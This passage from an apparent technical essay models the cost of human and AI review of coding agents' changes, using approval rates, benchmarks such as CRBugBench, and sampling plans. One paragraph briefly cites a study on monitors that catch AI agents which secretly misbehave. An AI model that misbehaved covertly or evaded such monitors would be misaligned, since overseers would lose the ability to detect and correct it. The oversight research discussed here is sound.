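The closest thing to such a test concerns commands rather than finished changes. Claude Code can ask the user for approval before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%.

High approval rates do not prove that users click without reading, although people often cite them as proof. Most commands are harmless. If 3% of prompts deserve rejection, a perfectly attentive user approves 97% of them, and so does someone who rejects 3% at random. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful or that agents improved. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do object to some things. But a plan is much more likely than a routine command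 to contain something a user would want to change. Interpreting the approval rate would require knowing what share of the prompts were dangerous.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

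The low-prevalence effect would predict that decline, but tiredness would also produce it, and people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with its own automated check. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so people are probably more careful on their own machines. But even if they were three times as careful, they would miss most of the dangerous commands.

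The 13.6% figure applies to approving individual actions. It does not estimate recall in code review, because reviewing a pull request takes much longer than the second or two needed to answer an approval prompt. The figure is still a strong reason not to rely on a long series of these prompts as the main protection for a live database.

### Does it help to see how the agent worked?

A diff shows only what an agent changed, while its trajectory, the record of its steps, also shows what it tried, assumed and tested. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers find more when they have the trajectory. The reviewers were AI agents, so the results apply to people only by analogy.

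Three coding agents each attempted the same 113 programming tasks. An AI model compared the resulting 339 changes with reference solutions and wrote 882 comments on the problems it found. Luo and colleagues then counted how many of these comments AI reviewers also made when given different access to the record.

| What the AI reviewer could use besides the code | Share of reference comments it made |
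|---|---|
| Nothing more | 23.0% |
| The full record | 25.9% |
| Only the messages from the record | 29.0% |
| A list of questions, each linked to evidence in the record | 30.4% |

The full record helped in only four of six combinations of coding agent and review tool, and the reviewers retrieved about a tenth of its text. Turning the record into specific questions worked better, especially for defects that made a task fail its tests. For those defects, the share rose from 22.9% to 40.4%, although there were only 51 such comments. These reviews also took longer and used several times as much computation.

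In one case, a record helped a reviewer find an error. An agent was adding a feature to cattrs, a Python library that converts data from one form to another. The agent recorded that its new code would still follow any custom conversion rules a programmer had set up. The reviewer tested this and found that the code ignored those rules. No one could have learned from the diff alone that the agent had relied on that assumption.

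In the study, only reviewers with the record could see the original task description, so part of the gain may come from knowing what the agent was supposed to do, which a human reviewer can usually find out anyway. Luo and colleagues did not measure how many of the reviewers' comments were wrong, and any extra false alarms would use up some of the time that the extra findings save.

People may benefit less than these reviewers did, because reading a long log takes them much longer. In *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), programmers disagreed about whether seeing the history of an AI conversation would affect their reviews. Kaufman and Murali found that written explanations of assertions gave programmers no overall benefit, so explanations alone don't seem to be enough. Jarmak argues that an explanation helps when it gives the reviewer something to check. A short list of the agent's untested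 assumptions is therefore more likely to help than the full log, but this still needs to be tested on people.

### A ceiling on recall

Extra time is of little use to a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to recognise a defect. Some participants in the experiments had the evidence of a defect on the screen and didn't recognise it, and one told Dissanayake and colleagues that they had accepted code without fully understanding it. These findings cast doubt on the exponential law's implication that a reviewer who reads for long enough finds every defect.

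Suppose a reviewer can find only a share D of defects, however long they read. The detection curve becomes s(V) = D × (1 − e^(−V/κ)), and the best review time is

V* = κ ln(D × q/q†)

For the example team, with an error rate of 5%, the results are as follows.

| Ceiling on recall (D) | Best minutes per change | Defects that escape each month | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 34.5 | 5 | 851 |
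| 80% | 31 | 15 | 1,295 |
| 60% | 27 | 25 | 1,723 |
| 40% | 21 | 35 | 2,122 |

A lower ceiling on the share of defects reviewers can catch makes the best review shorter and much less effective. With a ceiling of 60%, lengthening reviews to an hour would take another 552 hours a month and catch fewer than five more defects. Twenty defects would escape however long reviewers read. Review would still be worthwhile, since the team would lose 2,525 hours without it. The ceiling is a guess, because none of these experiments compared recall at several fixed review times. Recall of 40% to 50% in fairly short sittings is consistent with a ceiling of 60% or higher.

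A ceiling also means that a better agent reduces the number of escaped defects, which would otherwise stay the same. The share of changes in which a defect escapes is then q × (1 − D) + q†, and the first term shrinks as the error rate falls. At a ceiling of 60%, cutting the agent's error rate from 5% to 1% reduces escaped defects from 25 a month to 9.

A second reviewer can catch defects the first misses, but the gain is limited because reviewers tend to miss the same ones. If 8% of reviewers catch one kind of defect, 75% catch another, and the two kinds are equally common, a single reviewer catches 41.5% of defects on average. Two reviewers would catch 66% if their misses were independent, but they catch about 55% because both tend to miss the harder kind. A second reviewer helps most when they know something the first does not.

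The ceiling alone does not justify reading fewer changes more carefully. If the example team has 100 hours and a ceiling of 60%, it finds ten defects by spending six minutes on every change and five by spending thirty minutes on a random fifth. But if reviewers first need five minutes to understand each change, the team does better by reading fewer, as with the slow-starting curve. It then finds only two defects by spending six minutes on every change and still finds five by spending thirty minutes on a fifth. It finds the most, six, by spending about 16 minutes on each of 375 changes.

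Spreading reviewers' attention thinly also gives them long runs of changes with nothing wrong, during which their vigilance may fade. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues on catching AI agents that secretly misbehave. When automated monitors passed only selected cases to people, detection was about 15% better than with blanket oversight at the same rate of false alarms. That setting differs from ordinary code review, and the gain depends on how well the monitors select cases.

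## Automated checks before the human reviewer

Software can check every change before a person does, and it doesn't become less thorough after a long run of good ones. Besides the project's tests, a team can use static analysis and AI reviewers. Static analysis examines code without running it and flags known kinds of problems, such as a password written into a file. An AI reviewer is a model, usually itself an agent, that reads the change, looks through the rest of the project and comments on what it finds.

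In the cost formula, these checks lower the error rate that the human reviewer faces. If they find a share a of the defects, and the coding agent repairs those before a person looks, the error rate falls from q to q × (1 − a). The best review then becomes shorter by

κ ln(1/(1 − a))

Each halving of the remaining defects therefore saves the same amount of reading time, about 10 minutes per change at the example team's search time of 15 minutes. A check that catches 72% of defects cuts the best review time from 34.5 minutes to about 15. The monthly total falls from 851 hours to about 532, including the time to repair what the check finds. Five defects still escape each month, just as when the agent improves.

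The savings from several checks add up if each check misses defects independently of the others. A static analyser that catches 30% of defects would save another 5 minutes per change, but it would save nothing if the AI reviewer also catches those defects. The team's existing tests don't count towards a, because the 5% error rate applies to changes that have already passed them.

Human review stops paying once a exceeds 1 − q†/q. For the example team, that point is 90%.

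### Known bugs in real projects

The best measurement of how well AI reviewers find bugs comes from CRBugBench, a benchmark that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft present in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* It has 1,800 tasks, 1,000 from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two large private codebases at one company. Each task is a past change that introduced a bug, which people later confirmed and fixed. The AI reviewer gets the project as it stood at the time, with no hint that the change contains a bug, and writes a list of comments ranked by severity. Three AI judges then vote on whether any comment identifies the bug.

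In its top five comments, the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs in the open-source tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older, caught 47.7%. Newer models have come out since, so today's best figure is probably higher. On average, an Opus 5 review cost $2.97 and took just under 10 minutes. The example team would spend about $3,000 a month on these reviews and save some 320 hours, which is less than $10 per hour saved.

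A team can also choose how many of the ranked comments to act on. The catch rates below are for Opus 5, and the review times are calculated with the formula for the example team.

| AI comments used per change | Known bugs caught | Best human review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 34.5 minutes |
| Top one | 42% | 26 minutes |
| Up to three | 63% | 19.5 minutes |
| Up to five | 72% | 15.5 minutes |
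| Up to ten | 77% | 12 minutes |

The paper also gives a catch rate of 50% for people alone and 82.1% for people and Opus 5 together. Neither figure measures how well people review, because the researchers chose 500 bugs that human reviewers had pointed out before the merge and 500 that people found only afterwards, which fixed the human score at 50%. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the second group. Combined with the 100% that people caught in the first group, that averages to 82.1%. The researchers did come across the two kinds of bug about equally often, but that ratio depends on how strictly a project reviews its code, and it leaves out bugs nobody has found yet.

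Opus 5 missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, so people still add something. But it caught nearly two-thirds of the bugs that reviewers had missed.

The odds that an AI reviewer caught a bug were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the diff as when finding it required reading other files, knowing the project or running the program. AI reviewers also did worse on large changes and on changes that included several kinds of file. Human reviewers were better than AI reviewers at catching maintainability problems but worse at catching severe bugs.

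Six leading models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of their reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Across all the models, only 8% of steps involved running code. In one change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the change's description both stated that it worked correctly.

On the company's private code, catch rates fell by up to 25.5%. There, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. This difference explains about a fifth of the gap in catch rates. The models may also have been trained on some of the open-source code, but they cannot have been trained on the private code. If Opus 5's catch rate fell by 25.5%, it would find roughly half the bugs, and the best length for the example team's human review would be about 24 minutes.

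### Wrong patches that pass the tests

CRBugBench draws on changes made between 2015 and 2026, many of them before coding agents existed, so most of its bugs are probably human mistakes. Shen and colleagues tested AI reviewers on agents' mistakes, using the 90 Django patches described earlier, 55 of which were wrong. Three Claude models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the project and run their own tests.

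| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 47% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 60% | 9% | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 64% | 20% | $0.004 |
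| Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

The best setting caught 55% of the wrong patches, well below the 72% in CRBugBench. Part of the difference comes from the 32 wrong patches with doubtful labels. Of the other 23, Opus at high effort caught 15, or 65%. If *a* is between 55% and 65%, the best length for the example team's human review is about 19 to 23 minutes.

The price of an AI review hardly matters at this scale. Moving Opus from medium to high effort caught only one more wrong patch, at a cost of $2.30. In the example, where 5% of changes are wrong, each extra catch would cost about $28, which is still trivial compared with the 50 hours the team loses to an escaped defect. For the same reason, a cheaper model is worth using only if it catches about as many wrong patches. Haiku at high effort came close, with 27 catches against 29 for Opus at medium, but the sample is too small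 to show that they are equally good.

In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the automated reviewer described the defect and passed the patch anyway. It may have judged, sometimes reasonably, that the issue didn't require the behaviour the patch got wrong. A team that reads only the verdict would miss these warnings.

### Why the saving is smaller in practice

The formula assumes that the defects an automated check leaves behind are as easy to find as the ones it removes. CRBugBench suggests they are harder, because AI reviewers miss more of the bugs that require knowledge from outside the diff, and people struggle with those too. Suppose the remaining defects take the example team's reviewers 30 minutes to find on average instead of 15. The best review is then only 10 minutes long, because human review is less productive when defects are harder to find. Ten defects escape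 each month instead of five, and the total is 693 hours rather than 532.

False alarms also take up time. At the example team's error rate, Opus at high effort would correctly reject about 27 changes a month and wrongly reject about 54, so only one rejection in three would be justified. The team could tolerate this because Opus would save it nearly 200 hours a month, which is more than the false alarms would use up unless each one took over three and a half hours.

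Comments take people more time to handle than verdicts. In CRBugBench, Opus 5 wrote about six comments per change. For the example team, that would be over 6,000 a month, of which about 36 would identify one of the team's defects. Some of the others would point out real problems that the benchmark doesn't count. If a person had to check every comment, spending three minutes on each would use up all the time saved.

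Asking an AI reviewer to look harder may increase false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol caught about 5 percentage points more of the bugs in CRBugBench when its instructions encouraged a more comprehensive list, but it also wrote about 50% more comments. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more detailed instructions can make models report errors in correct code. CRBugBench doesn't measure false alarms, so it would not detect this.

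People also may not use the AI's findings in the way the formula assumes. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports the controlled experiment mentioned earlier, in which AI-written reviews shifted developers' attention but did not help them find more of the serious defects. The researchers planted defects in small programs and had 29 developers do 72 reviews. Some developers started without a review, some with one by GPT-4, and some with one that was presented as automatic but listed every planted defect.

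Developers found a median of 50% of the planted defects whether they started from scratch or from GPT-4's review. That review had already listed 42% of the defects on average, so the developers added very little. Even a complete list of the defects saved no time, because developers had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

GPT-4 is long out of date as a reviewer, but people didn't finish sooner even with the complete list, which stands in for a much better reviewer. If the example team's reviewers spent 15 minutes on each change and found nothing beyond the AI's comments, the monthly total would be about 980 hours, which is worse than having no AI reviewer. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the automated review only after they have written their own. This keeps their reviews independent, but they spend time finding defects the software has already found.

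Survey evidence is consistent with this. At Newman and colleagues' company, 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. But those who used AI for review found it slightly harder than others to keep up with the volume, perhaps because overloaded people are the first to turn to AI. 89% of respondents checked whether AI comments on a change were valid. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors deal with the AI's comments before submitting a change. This spares the reviewer most of the false alarms, and the formula also assumes it.

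### When the writer and the reviewer share blind spots

If a coding agent responds to an AI reviewer's comments without human involvement, a false alarm can make correct code wrong. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a solution, and a reviewer then kept or replaced it without being able to run anything.

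| Writer | Correct before review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed its own solutions, it fixed three wrong ones and broke three correct ones. GPT-5.5 also fixed three of Claude's solutions, but it broke thirteen. A reviewer with Claude's rates would fix about 15 of the example team's 50 wrong changes a month and break about 27 of its 950 correct ones. The counts are small, and rerunning the tests would catch some of the damage. But a reviewer that rewrites code can do more harm when the writer is better, because more of the code is already correct.

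On these problems, the reviewer's ability mattered more than its independence. GPT-5.5 improved its own work considerably, and replacing Claude with a different but weaker reviewer made matters worse. These results don't support a rule that the reviewer must be a different model.

Still, a model reviewing its own work may well miss the errors it tends to make. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh reviews by the same model together found 64 of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85. However, GPT-5.4 also found 64 on its own, and the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. So the gain could come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than a different one.

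Two different models also miss many of the same errors. If the models in the mixed pair had missed errors independently, they would have found about 96 of the 150. Song's study is small, and it matched comments to errors with an automatic procedure of unmeasured accuracy. Other runs of the mixed pair also found fewer errors.

In CRBugBench, a larger test, combining reviews from different models was no better than combining repeated reviews from one model. One review by GPT-5.6 Sol caught 57% of the bugs. Combining three of its reviews raised this to 61%, while combining reviews by three different models gave 60%. Three reviewers who each caught 57% and made independent mistakes would together catch 92%. The agent that merged the lists may have dropped some findings, but the size of the gap suggests that most of the remaining bugs are hard for all of these models. The combined reviews also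 cost more than three times as much as one.

Shared training data may be one reason models make the same mistakes. In the Django experiment, Opus appeared to recall the official fix in many of its reviews. It accepted 71% of the wrong patches in those reviews and 46% in the others. It may have accepted patches that resembled the fix without checking further, or those patches may simply have been harder to judge.

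Writer and reviewer can also rely on the same false statement, as in the Selenium case. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) cites a benchmark in which misleading descriptions led review agents to approve changes that reintroduced security holes. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined the files that tell coding agents how to work in a project, and found that AI reviewers raised less than 4% of the problems human reviewers had raised. An AI reviewer praised the folder structure in one such file, which pointed to a folder that didn't exist.

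Asking more models of a similar kind for their opinions does little about errors of this kind. A check that runs the code depends less on what anyone wrote about the code. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* studies an automated reviewer that relies on such checks and gives no verdict when none is available. A person would then have to review the changes left without a verdict.

### Whether human inspection still pays

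In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026), a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that routine human review should end because agents can find defects, enforce style and explain changes more cheaply than people can. He argues that having people approve code written by agents will not work, because they cannot keep up and soon approve whatever looks plausible. He adds that as AI reviewers catch more defects, human reviewers have fewer to find but take just as long, so human review is no longer worth the time it takes. Monperrus would keep human review for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code for which a named person must answer.

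The paper presents no new data, and some of its claims are too strong. It describes agents' reviews as instantaneous and deterministic, but those in CRBugBench took nearly 10 minutes, and in Song's experiment repeated reviews by one model shared only about half their findings. Monperrus acknowledges that a model may overlook its own typical errors. The proposed remedies include using reviewers that flag when they are uncertain and requiring several independent reviewers to agree, though requiring agreement helped little in CRBugBench.

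The economic argument is stronger. On the example team's figures, an AI reviewer that catches 72% of defects, with no human review, brings the monthly total to 725 hours, compared with 851 for human review alone. A team that could have only one of them should choose the AI reviewer. Human review is still worth adding, because the best human review lowers the total further, to 532 hours.

How much human reviewers add depends on how long they take to find each defect the AI missed, which none of these studies measured. If they take 30 minutes per defect, adding human review saves about 32 hours a month. Above 42 minutes, it saves nothing. Monperrus could therefore be right even though the best AI reviewers miss more than a quarter of known bugs.

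The right amount of human review also depends on how difficult the change is. Suppose again that 800 of the team's changes are routine, with an error rate of 1%, and 200 are difficult, with a rate of 21%. Human review of a routine change takes more time than it saves once automated checks catch half the defects, which the best AI reviewers seem to do on open-source code. For a difficult change, the checks would have to catch about 98%. If an AI reviewer catches 72% of the defects in both kinds, the team should skip human review of the routine changes and spend 37 minutes on each difficult one. That takes 123 hours a month and brings the total to about 310 hours, compared with 600 without the AI reviewer. AI reviewers catch fewer bugs in large and complex changes, so the difficult ones probably deserve more time. On private code, where catch rates are lower, even routine changes may need human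 review.

This is close to Monperrus's own proposal, except that the people would be busy every day. Crosley makes a similar objection from experience in *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*. Crosley runs three review agents on every change and agrees that people should stop inspecting code line by line. But agents check a change against their instructions, and somebody must decide whether those instructions describe what people need. Crosley therefore expects people to shift their effort to writing the specification and answering for the result.

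Crosley's evidence is anecdotal, but the Django experiment lends it some support. When an AI reviewer described a defect but passed the patch anyway, it was still unclear whether the behaviour mattered. Someone who knows what the software is for can often decide that in a minute, without reading the rest of the change.

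## Choosing which changes to review, and sampling the rest

Choosing which of an agent's changes to review is similar to choosing which incoming parts to inspect, a problem manufacturers have long faced. One option is to inspect a random fraction of each delivery. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) recounts that the American statistician W. Edwards Deming denounced this practice in 1986 as a waste of money and proposed a simpler rule.

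### Deming's all-or-none rule

Deming divided the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of letting a defective one through. The buyer should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above that ratio, and none if it is below.

The same rule follows from the cost formula when every review has a fixed length. A review of V minutes that finds a share d of defects saves q × d × (c − R) minutes on average. If the team reviews a fraction f of its changes, chosen at random, the expected cost of one change is

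q × c + f × (V − q × d × (c − R))

This rises or falls in a straight line as f grows, so the cheapest f is always 0 or 1. Reviewing everything is cheaper when

q > V/(d × (c − R))

For the example team, a 34.5-minute review finds 90% of defects, and the threshold error rate is 1.3%. The team should read every change at an error rate of 5%, but none at 1% if every review must take 34.5 minutes. At 1%, reviewing every change for ten minutes would be better than reviewing none. Deming's rule therefore fits best where short reviews are nearly useless, for instance because the reviewer needs most of the time just to understand the change.

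SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) repeats two of Deming's examples. A television maker tested every integrated circuit at 30 cents each, although repairing a set with a bad circuit cost only $30. Testing every circuit would have saved money only if more than 1% were bad. Just 0.015% were, so testing the 60 circuits in each set wasted nearly $18. In a department store, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so an error rate of 0.1%, above the break-even rate of 0.05%, justified checking every transaction.

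Both examples assume a stable process. SPC for Excel warns that even when the rule recommends no inspection, the buyer must inspect enough to know that the supplier's defect rate is holding steady. A coding agent is less stable than a circuit factory because its model, instructions and tasks all change. The rule also treats every item as equally risky, but changes to an online shop's payment code are riskier than changes to its button colours.

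A third assumption is that each error does harm separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models agents whose errors spread through other unchecked work, so that the last few actions left unreviewed add the most damage. If an unreviewed action does, on average, about a third as much harm as a review costs, Deming would review nothing, but the best policy in this model is to review about a fifth of actions. When the harm reaches 80% of the review cost, the best policy is to review more than nine-tenths. Agents do build on one another's code, so some spread is likely, but these fractions depend on a rate of spread that the paper assumes rather than measures.

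### Dividing review time between unlike changes

Suppose 900 of the example team's monthly changes are routine and 100 are sensitive, such as edits to the payment code. Routine changes have an error rate of 4%, and catching a defect saves 600 minutes. Sensitive changes have an error rate of 14%, and catching a defect saves 24,600 minutes. Averaged over all 1,000 changes, these figures are still 5% and 3,000 minutes.

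The team can apply the formula for the best review time to each class separately:

V = κ ln(q × (c − R)/κ)

With a search time of 15 minutes for both classes, this gives about 7 minutes for a routine change and 81.5 minutes for a sensitive one. The table compares that policy with several others.

| Policy | Minutes per routine change | Minutes per sensitive change | Hours of review | Routine defects that escape | Sensitive defects that escape | Total hours |
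|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best time for each class | 7 | 81.5 | 242 | 22.5 | 0.06 | 517 |
| Best single time | 48 | 48 | 799 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1,074 |
| Time based on the two averages | 34.5 | 34.5 | 576 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 1,211 |
| 100 hours, best division | 0 | 60 | 100 | 36 | 0.3 | 590 |
| 100 hours, divided equally | 6 | 6 | 100 | 24 | 9.4 | 4,214 |

Compared with using the best single review time for every class, treating the classes separately halves the total and uses less than a third of the review time. It also lets through about eleven times as many defects, but nearly all of them are routine. Sensitive defects escape about once every 16 months instead of more than once every two months. A team that judged its review by counting escaped defects would therefore pick the wrong policy.

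The third row shows how averages can mislead. Across all changes, the error rate averages 5% and the loss averages 3,000 minutes, but the changes most likely to be wrong also do the most harm when they are wrong. The average loss per defect is therefore 7,320 minutes rather than 3,000.

If the team has only 100 hours, a minute spent on one change is a minute taken from another. Economists call the value of that lost opportunity a shadow price. Written as p, it enters the formula in the same place as an expensive reviewer's time did:

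V = κ ln(q × (c − R)/(p × κ))

The team raises p until the reviews fit the available hours, and skips any class of changes for which the result is negative. Here p is 4.2, so one more minute of review would prevent 4.2 minutes of later losses. Every sensitive change gets an hour of review. Routine changes get none unless the team has more than about 124 hours available.

The formula uses a logarithm, so rough estimates are enough. Doubling the assumed harm of a sensitive defect lengthens the review by only ten minutes. Misclassifying a change matters far more, so the team needs a reliable way to classify changes.

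*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's machine-learned score for predicting how likely a change is to cause a production incident. In the paper's example, flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, which is a large enough difference to guide how review time is divided. Meta uses the score in RADAR, a system that merges some low-risk changes without human review. Changes that went through RADAR had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. But RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so these figures are stronger evidence that the selection works than that skipping review is harmless.

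The value of a review depends on more than the likelihood of error. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ranks AI answers by likelihood of error × ease of correction × severity ÷ cost of review. The test used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, with capacity to review 144. Nearly all the answers chosen were wrong under both the full score and likelihood alone, but the full score selected 102 errors that could be corrected mechanically, compared with 43 for likelihood alone.

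The full score also left more severity-weighted error unreviewed, because some severe errors were hard to correct. In code review, a reviewer can block a dangerous change without knowing how to repair it, so a team should give ease of correction much less weight than Park and colleagues do. In the cost formula, the first minute of review is worth q × (c − R)/κ minutes, and ranking changes by that quantity puts the weight on how easily a reviewer can find the defect.

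A team that doesn't know where its agent is weak can find out while auditing. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tested this on a language model that extracted social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. An auditing program that used the results so far to choose each next case learned to concentrate on the weak categories. Such methods reduce human checking by varying amounts. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) tested a policy that learned where human checks were most useful. In simulations, it needed up to 22.7% fewer checks than an even spread, but on data from a real survey it needed at most 4.5% fewer.

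### Judging a batch from a sample

When nobody knows the error rate, reviewing a random sample can be worthwhile, even though it is never the best choice under Deming's formula, because the team can use the sample to judge whether the rate is above or below the threshold. In acceptance sampling, the traditional way to use this information, an inspector checks a random sample from a batch, or "lot", and accepts the whole batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024) traces the best-known plans to a 1950 US military standard, a compromise between schemes that the Army and Navy had used in the Second World War. The current international standard, ISO 2859-1, is largely the same as the 1989 military version.

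An operating characteristic curve gives the probability of accepting the batch under such a plan at each possible error rate. Suppose the example team reviews a random sample of 50 of the month's 1,000 changes and accepts the rest if it finds no more than one defect.

| True error rate | Chance of acceptance if reviewers find every defect | Chance of acceptance if they find 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 96% |
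| 2% | 74% | 88% |
| 5% | 28% | 56% |
| 10% | 3% | 19% |

Statisticians call the chance that the plan rejects a good batch the producer's risk, and the chance that it accepts a bad one the consumer's risk. A larger sample reduces both. Reviewers who miss errors make the agent look better than it is, which raises the consumer's risk. If they catch only 60% of wrong changes, the plan will more often than not accept a batch in which 5% of changes are wrong.

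The "acceptable quality limit", or AQL, that suppliers quote for these plans is the worst quality that the plan accepts 95% of the time. Baudin warns that many buyers mistake it for the worst quality they will receive. The example plan has an AQL of about 0.7%, yet even with perfect reviewers it accepts more than a quarter of batches with an error rate of 5%.

A batch also has to be reasonably uniform. *Attribute Sampling Plans* quotes a definition of a lot as product accumulated under conditions that the inspector considers uniform. Changes from two agents, or from one agent before and after a model update, are therefore better treated as separate batches, even if they fall in the same month. Monthly decisions also suit code less well than deliveries of parts, because by the end of the month the team has either merged the changes or kept a thousand of them waiting. If the changes are already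 merged, rejecting them means looking for faults in live software.

### Dodge's continuous plan

In 1943, Harold Dodge, one of the founders of statistical quality control, published CSP-1, a sampling plan for continuous production. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) reviews CSP-1 and the many plans derived from it. Applied to code, CSP-1 works as follows.

1. Review every change until i changes in a row contain no defect.
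2. Then review only a fraction f of changes, chosen at random.
3. When one of these contains a defect, fix it and go back to step 1.

The number i is the clearance number. If the error rate is steady and reviewers find every defect, a spell of full review lasts for an average of (1 − (1 − q)^i)/(q × (1 − q)^i) changes, and a spell of sampling lasts for 1/(f × q). Combining the two gives the long-run share of changes reviewed:

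F = f/(f + (1 − f) × (1 − q)^i)

With a clearance number of 50 and a sampling fraction of 10%, the plan gives these results.

| Error rate | Share reviewed | Defects that escape per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12% | 4 |
| 1% | 16% | 8 |
| 2% | 23% | 15 |
| 5% | 59% | 20 |
| 10% | 96% | 4 |

A bad agent rarely gets 50 clean changes in a row, so people review almost everything it does. Escaped defects peak at only 22 per 1,000 changes, when the agent's error rate is about 4%. At that rate, the agent reaches the sampling stage fairly often but still makes plenty of mistakes. Dodge called this worst case the average outgoing quality limit, and it holds even if nobody knows the error rate.

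The plan's limit depends on the error rate being steady. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan guarantees a different limit when the rate varies. In Hryniewicz's notation, this limit is (1/f − 1)/(1/f + i), which is 15% for the example plan, or 150 defects per 1,000 changes. Reaching it would require an agent that made no mistakes during full review and nothing but mistakes during sampling. Hryniewicz thinks a sudden jump from good quality to bad is a far more realistic danger. How quickly sampling reveals such a jump affects the cost of finding errors late.

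The plan limits defects but not total hours, so the team still has to choose i and f sensibly. Suppose each review takes 34.5 minutes and finds 90% of defects, and the example team doesn't know whether its agent's error rate is 5% or 1%. The monthly totals, in hours, are as follows.

| Policy | Error rate 5% | Error rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 851 | 631 |
| Review nothing | 2,525 | 505 |
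| CSP-1 with i = 50, f = 10% | 1,644 | 524 |
| CSP-1 with i = 200, f = 10% | 852 | 556 |

A clearance number of 50 is too low. It saves 107 hours a month if the agent's error rate is 1% but loses 793 if the rate is 5%, so the team would have to be almost 90% sure of the lower rate before using it. A clearance number of 200 saves 75 hours a month at the lower rate and loses almost nothing at the higher one. It is safer because an agent with a 5% error rate gets through 50 reviews without a visible defect in one attempt in ten, but almost never gets through 200.

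Switching back and forth creates a staffing problem, because few teams can find ten times as many reviewing hours every other week. With i = 50, perfect reviewers and an error rate of 5%, the team would alternate between roughly a week of reviewing everything and a week of reviewing a tenth. Dodge and a colleague later proposed CSP-2, which returns to full review only if a second defect turns up within a set number of sampled changes after the first. Other plans have several sampling levels, such as a tenth, then a hundredth, and move up or down one level at a time. These plans suit a team whose typical defect is minor, such as a misaligned button, but for payment code it is more sensible to go straight back to full review after one defect.

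A sequential test reaches a decision with fewer reviews because the team checks the evidence after each one and stops once it is strong enough. To tell an error rate of 1% from one of 5%, a team could start with a score of zero, add 1 for each clean review and subtract 39 for each defect found. If the team accepts a 5% chance of rejecting an agent whose rate is 1% and a 10% chance of passing one whose rate is 5%, it can conclude that the rate is 1% when the score reaches about 55, or 5% when the score falls to about −70. On average, the test takes about 80 reviews if the true rate is 1% and nearly 60 if it is 5%.

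*AgentAssay* (2026) applies the same kind of test to AI agents, using repeated automated trials rather than human review. It tests whether an agent's success rate has dropped from 90% to 80%. The sequential version needs about 52 trials if nothing has changed and about 34 if the agent has got worse, less than half as many as a test of fixed size.

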